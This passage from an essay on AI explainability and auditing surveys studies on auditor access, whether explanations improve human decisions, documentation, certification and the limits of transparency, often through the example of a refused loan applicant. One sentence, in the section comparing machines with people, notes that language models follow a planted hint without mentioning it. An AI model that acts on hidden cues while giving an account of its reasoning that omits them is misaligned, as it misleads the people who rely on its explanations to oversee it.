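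Outside auditors still get deeper access only if the developer agrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, code and training data as highly limited, though exceptions include tests by the US and British government institutes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes matching access to risk. For a minor update, it might be enough to let evaluators query the model and give them minimal information. A large jump in capabilities would call for partial access to the internals and substantial information. At the highest level, evaluators would get full internal access.

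Regulators investigating an accident often have the least access to the AI system. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), they typically have only inputs and outputs, while the company that deployed the model has the logs and prompts, and the model's owner has the weights and training data. Insiders also miss some of the system's behaviour. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

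Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run programs on the developer's servers without access to copy the parameters, or having them work in a secure room on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had. This should be the easiest of their recommendations to adopt. It matters because a finding of no bias is much weaker evidence after 200 queries than after a month with the training data.

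### Do explanations improve decisions?

Experiments can test whether explanations help a professional user, but the result depends heavily on the comparison group. People given AI advice and an explanation usually do better than people without AI, but most of that gain comes from the advice.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people had to classify cases. The results are standardised mean differences:

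$$\text{SMD}\approx\frac{\text{mean accuracy with explanations}-\text{mean accuracy in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy}}$$

People who received AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people without AI (4,589 participants) and 0.09 better than people who received only the advice (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is less than one percentage point. In the studies with a low risk of bias, this gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no clear difference.

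A tougher comparison is between the person and AI working together and whichever of them does better alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 74 papers and found that the combination did worse by 0.23 on average. It did better where people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, but adding a person lowered performance where the AI was more accurate.

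Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same papers and found that only 10 of the 74 had told participants the right answer after each case. When participants received explanations but not this feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the human or AI alone by 0.31. When they received both, it did better by 0.3, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference.

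If feedback does matter, lending is at a disadvantage. A loan takes years to go wrong, and an officer never learns whether a refused applicant, such as ours, would have repaid, so the officer can't find out if the refusal was a mistake.

The main danger is over-reliance, which means following advice that is wrong. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 37.7% overruled it if it came with an explanation and 40.0% if it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations therefore seem to have made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI in general. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

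Fluent text may add to this problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased reliance without improving average accuracy. With persuasive explanations, fewer participants were more accurate than the AI. In an experiment described in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), 228 experienced evaluators screened proposals for a social-innovation competition. Recommendations alone improved their decisions. When the model added a written rationale, evaluators followed its recommendations more often, particularly its mistaken recommendations to reject, and their decisions were no better. This is worrying for lenders, who can't see what they lose by wrongly refusing an applicant.

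*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a counterexample from an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, compared with 60% for the model alone. The people who saw explanations followed correct answers more often and caught more of the wrong ones, though still fewer than half.

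A plausible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld had already proposed that explanations help mainly when people can use them to verify the answer. A loan officer can't use "The default lowered the score by 30 points" to verify that the applicant will fail to repay, or that the default is the applicant's. With "matched on name only; date of birth not compared", the officer would at least have something to check.

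Showing people a model's mechanism does not guarantee that they will use the model well either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Those who could see a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. But they were no better at deciding when to follow the model, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

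Medical studies of explainable AI have mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies, but some of these compared AI plus explanations with no AI, so they can't isolate the effect of the explanation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* finds that wrong AI advice substantially lowers clinicians' performance, and that explanations sometimes make clinicians more likely to accept it.

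### Do documentation and disclosure help?

Studies of documentation are harder to compare because they measure different outcomes. Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and gave 11 of them a datasheet as well. Thinking aloud as they worked, the engineers with a datasheet raised ethical problems earlier and more often. Datasheets are meant to have this effect, but the study was small, and raising a problem does not fix it. Weixin Liang and colleagues surveyed the model cards on Hugging Face and also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads of those models then rose moderately. This suggests that documentation attracts users, but it does not show that they chose better models.

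The evidence is more encouraging for published audit results. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis systems from three named companies often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, the three companies' error rates for this group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Other causes are possible because the companies weren't assigned at random, but public embarrassment is the obvious explanation. The auditors needed only query access and a well-chosen set of photographs, and the public needed no explanation of how the systems worked.

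### What researchers study

New explanation methods usually appear without evidence that they help anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified 617 papers and found that only 11% included a user study. About 31% of the 617 papers dealt with concepts inside models (including work on sparse autoencoders), 19% with mechanistic interpretability, 18% with feature attribution and only 2% with training-data attribution.

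Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked the 34 people in their survey why they had wanted explanations in a recent project. Of these, 58.8% named understanding patterns in data, the same share named enhancing trust, and 52.9% named debugging. Only three people (8.8%) named compliance with regulations.

Neither sample is good evidence that the field is indifferent to regulators, though these figures give that impression. The papers came only from machine-learning conferences, not from those on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The researchers searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and related words, so they may have missed work on training data that used other terms. A language model classified the papers, and the researchers agreed with 22 of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

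Of the survey's respondents, 70.6% were academics and 17.6% worked in industry, so a bank's compliance staff might have answered quite differently. The main results also exclude nine people who used only interpretable models.

### Can testing replace explanation?

If explanations do so little for decisions, perhaps people should test systems instead of asking how they work. Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. He argued that where scientists understand the causes of disease poorly, careful evidence that a system is accurate is worth more than a plausible account of its reasoning. Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. A trial in the late 1980s also offers some support for his view. It tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. There was a sensible explanation of why the drugs should save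 lives, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who did not.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues more generally that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to other goals, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions. Krishnan favors pursuing those goals directly, because insisting on interpretability rules out other ways of reaching them. The face-analysis audits are one such alternative.

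Afroogh and colleagues want scientific communities to certify AI systems, with qualified experts testing the outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. They distinguish trust, which is psychological confidence, from reliance, which consistent performance can justify even if nobody understands the system. They criticise post-hoc explanations meant to win users' trust, a narrower target than their title suggests. They accept that the same tools can help with debugging and that researchers should study models' internals.

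The experiments on advice largely support this position for professional users. A loan officer probably gains more from reliable error rates than from SHAP values. But a test can only find failures in the cases it includes. If a condition affects one patient in 10,000, a test on 5,000 patients has a 61% chance of including nobody who has it.

A good average score can also hide a failure. In 2020, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays showed patients who already had a chest drain, a treatment for the condition. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who still need a diagnosis. A test measured this gap, but someone first had to think of separating patients with drains from those without. An explanation that highlights the drain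 could suggest the idea.

The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk would have passed an accuracy test on past records. London's partial answer is to restrict each system to the task it has been validated for. Predicting deaths under the usual care is a different task from deciding whom to send home. But people have to notice the difference, and physicians noticed it here because they could read the model.

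Certification is least convincing for the affected person. Suppose independent experts certify that 99% of the lender's decisions are correct, and our applicant belongs to the other 1%. The applicant can't discover this from the certificate. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. This reason for explanation doesn't depend on whether explanations raise average accuracy, so the experiments can't refute it. But it requires the explanation to be useful to the person, and "the default on file, supplied by this bureau" is more useful than a diagram of a neural network.

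### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

A human loan officer can't describe the workings of their own brain, and applicants don't expect them to. In 2018, John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued that many demands for transparent algorithms rest on a double standard, because we let people explain their decisions by what they believed and wanted. Zerilli and his colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be much the same, and that asking for details of the architecture is usually too much.

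The reasons people give for their choices are less reliable than they sound. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet no shopper named its position as a reason. Language models do something similar when they follow a planted hint without mentioning it.

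Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do justify a higher standard for algorithms, and discussed automated transport as an example. It also seems fair to demand more of algorithms in lending, because their mistakes spread further and they are easier to check. A bad formula affects every applicant, while a prejudiced officer affects only the applicants that officer meets. Anyone with query access can also submit the same application again without the default, but an officer asked to decide again would remember the first decision.

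These reasons justify more testing and better records for algorithms, but they don't show that every applicant needs to understand the mechanism. Zerilli and colleagues may therefore be right about the kind of explanation people are owed. The comparison should also raise the standard for human decision-makers. For example, the municipality that assessed a recruitment tool ended up logging its staff's informal decisions as well.

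### Seeing without being able to act

All of this assumes that somebody can act on the information. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency, and the first is that it can be disconnected from power. If people reveal a wrong and nothing changes, the public may become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford also object that the ideal of transparency puts the burden on individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it.

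*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* therefore calls transparency meaningful only if it is technically feasible, connects to people's lives and supports the possibility of action. One of its cases is Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers had no way to share information about clients. Two researchers built a separate site, Turkopticon, where workers could report how clients had behaved. Workers could then use one another's reports to pursue better jobs without learning anything about Amazon's software.

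The refused applicant can act only if someone at the lender or the credit bureau has the authority to delete the stranger's default and the duty to score the application again. A loan officer who recognises the mistake needs permission to overrule the score and enough time to look at the file. An auditor needs the right to publish, because if the contract forbids it, only the company that paid for the audit can decide whether to act on the findings.
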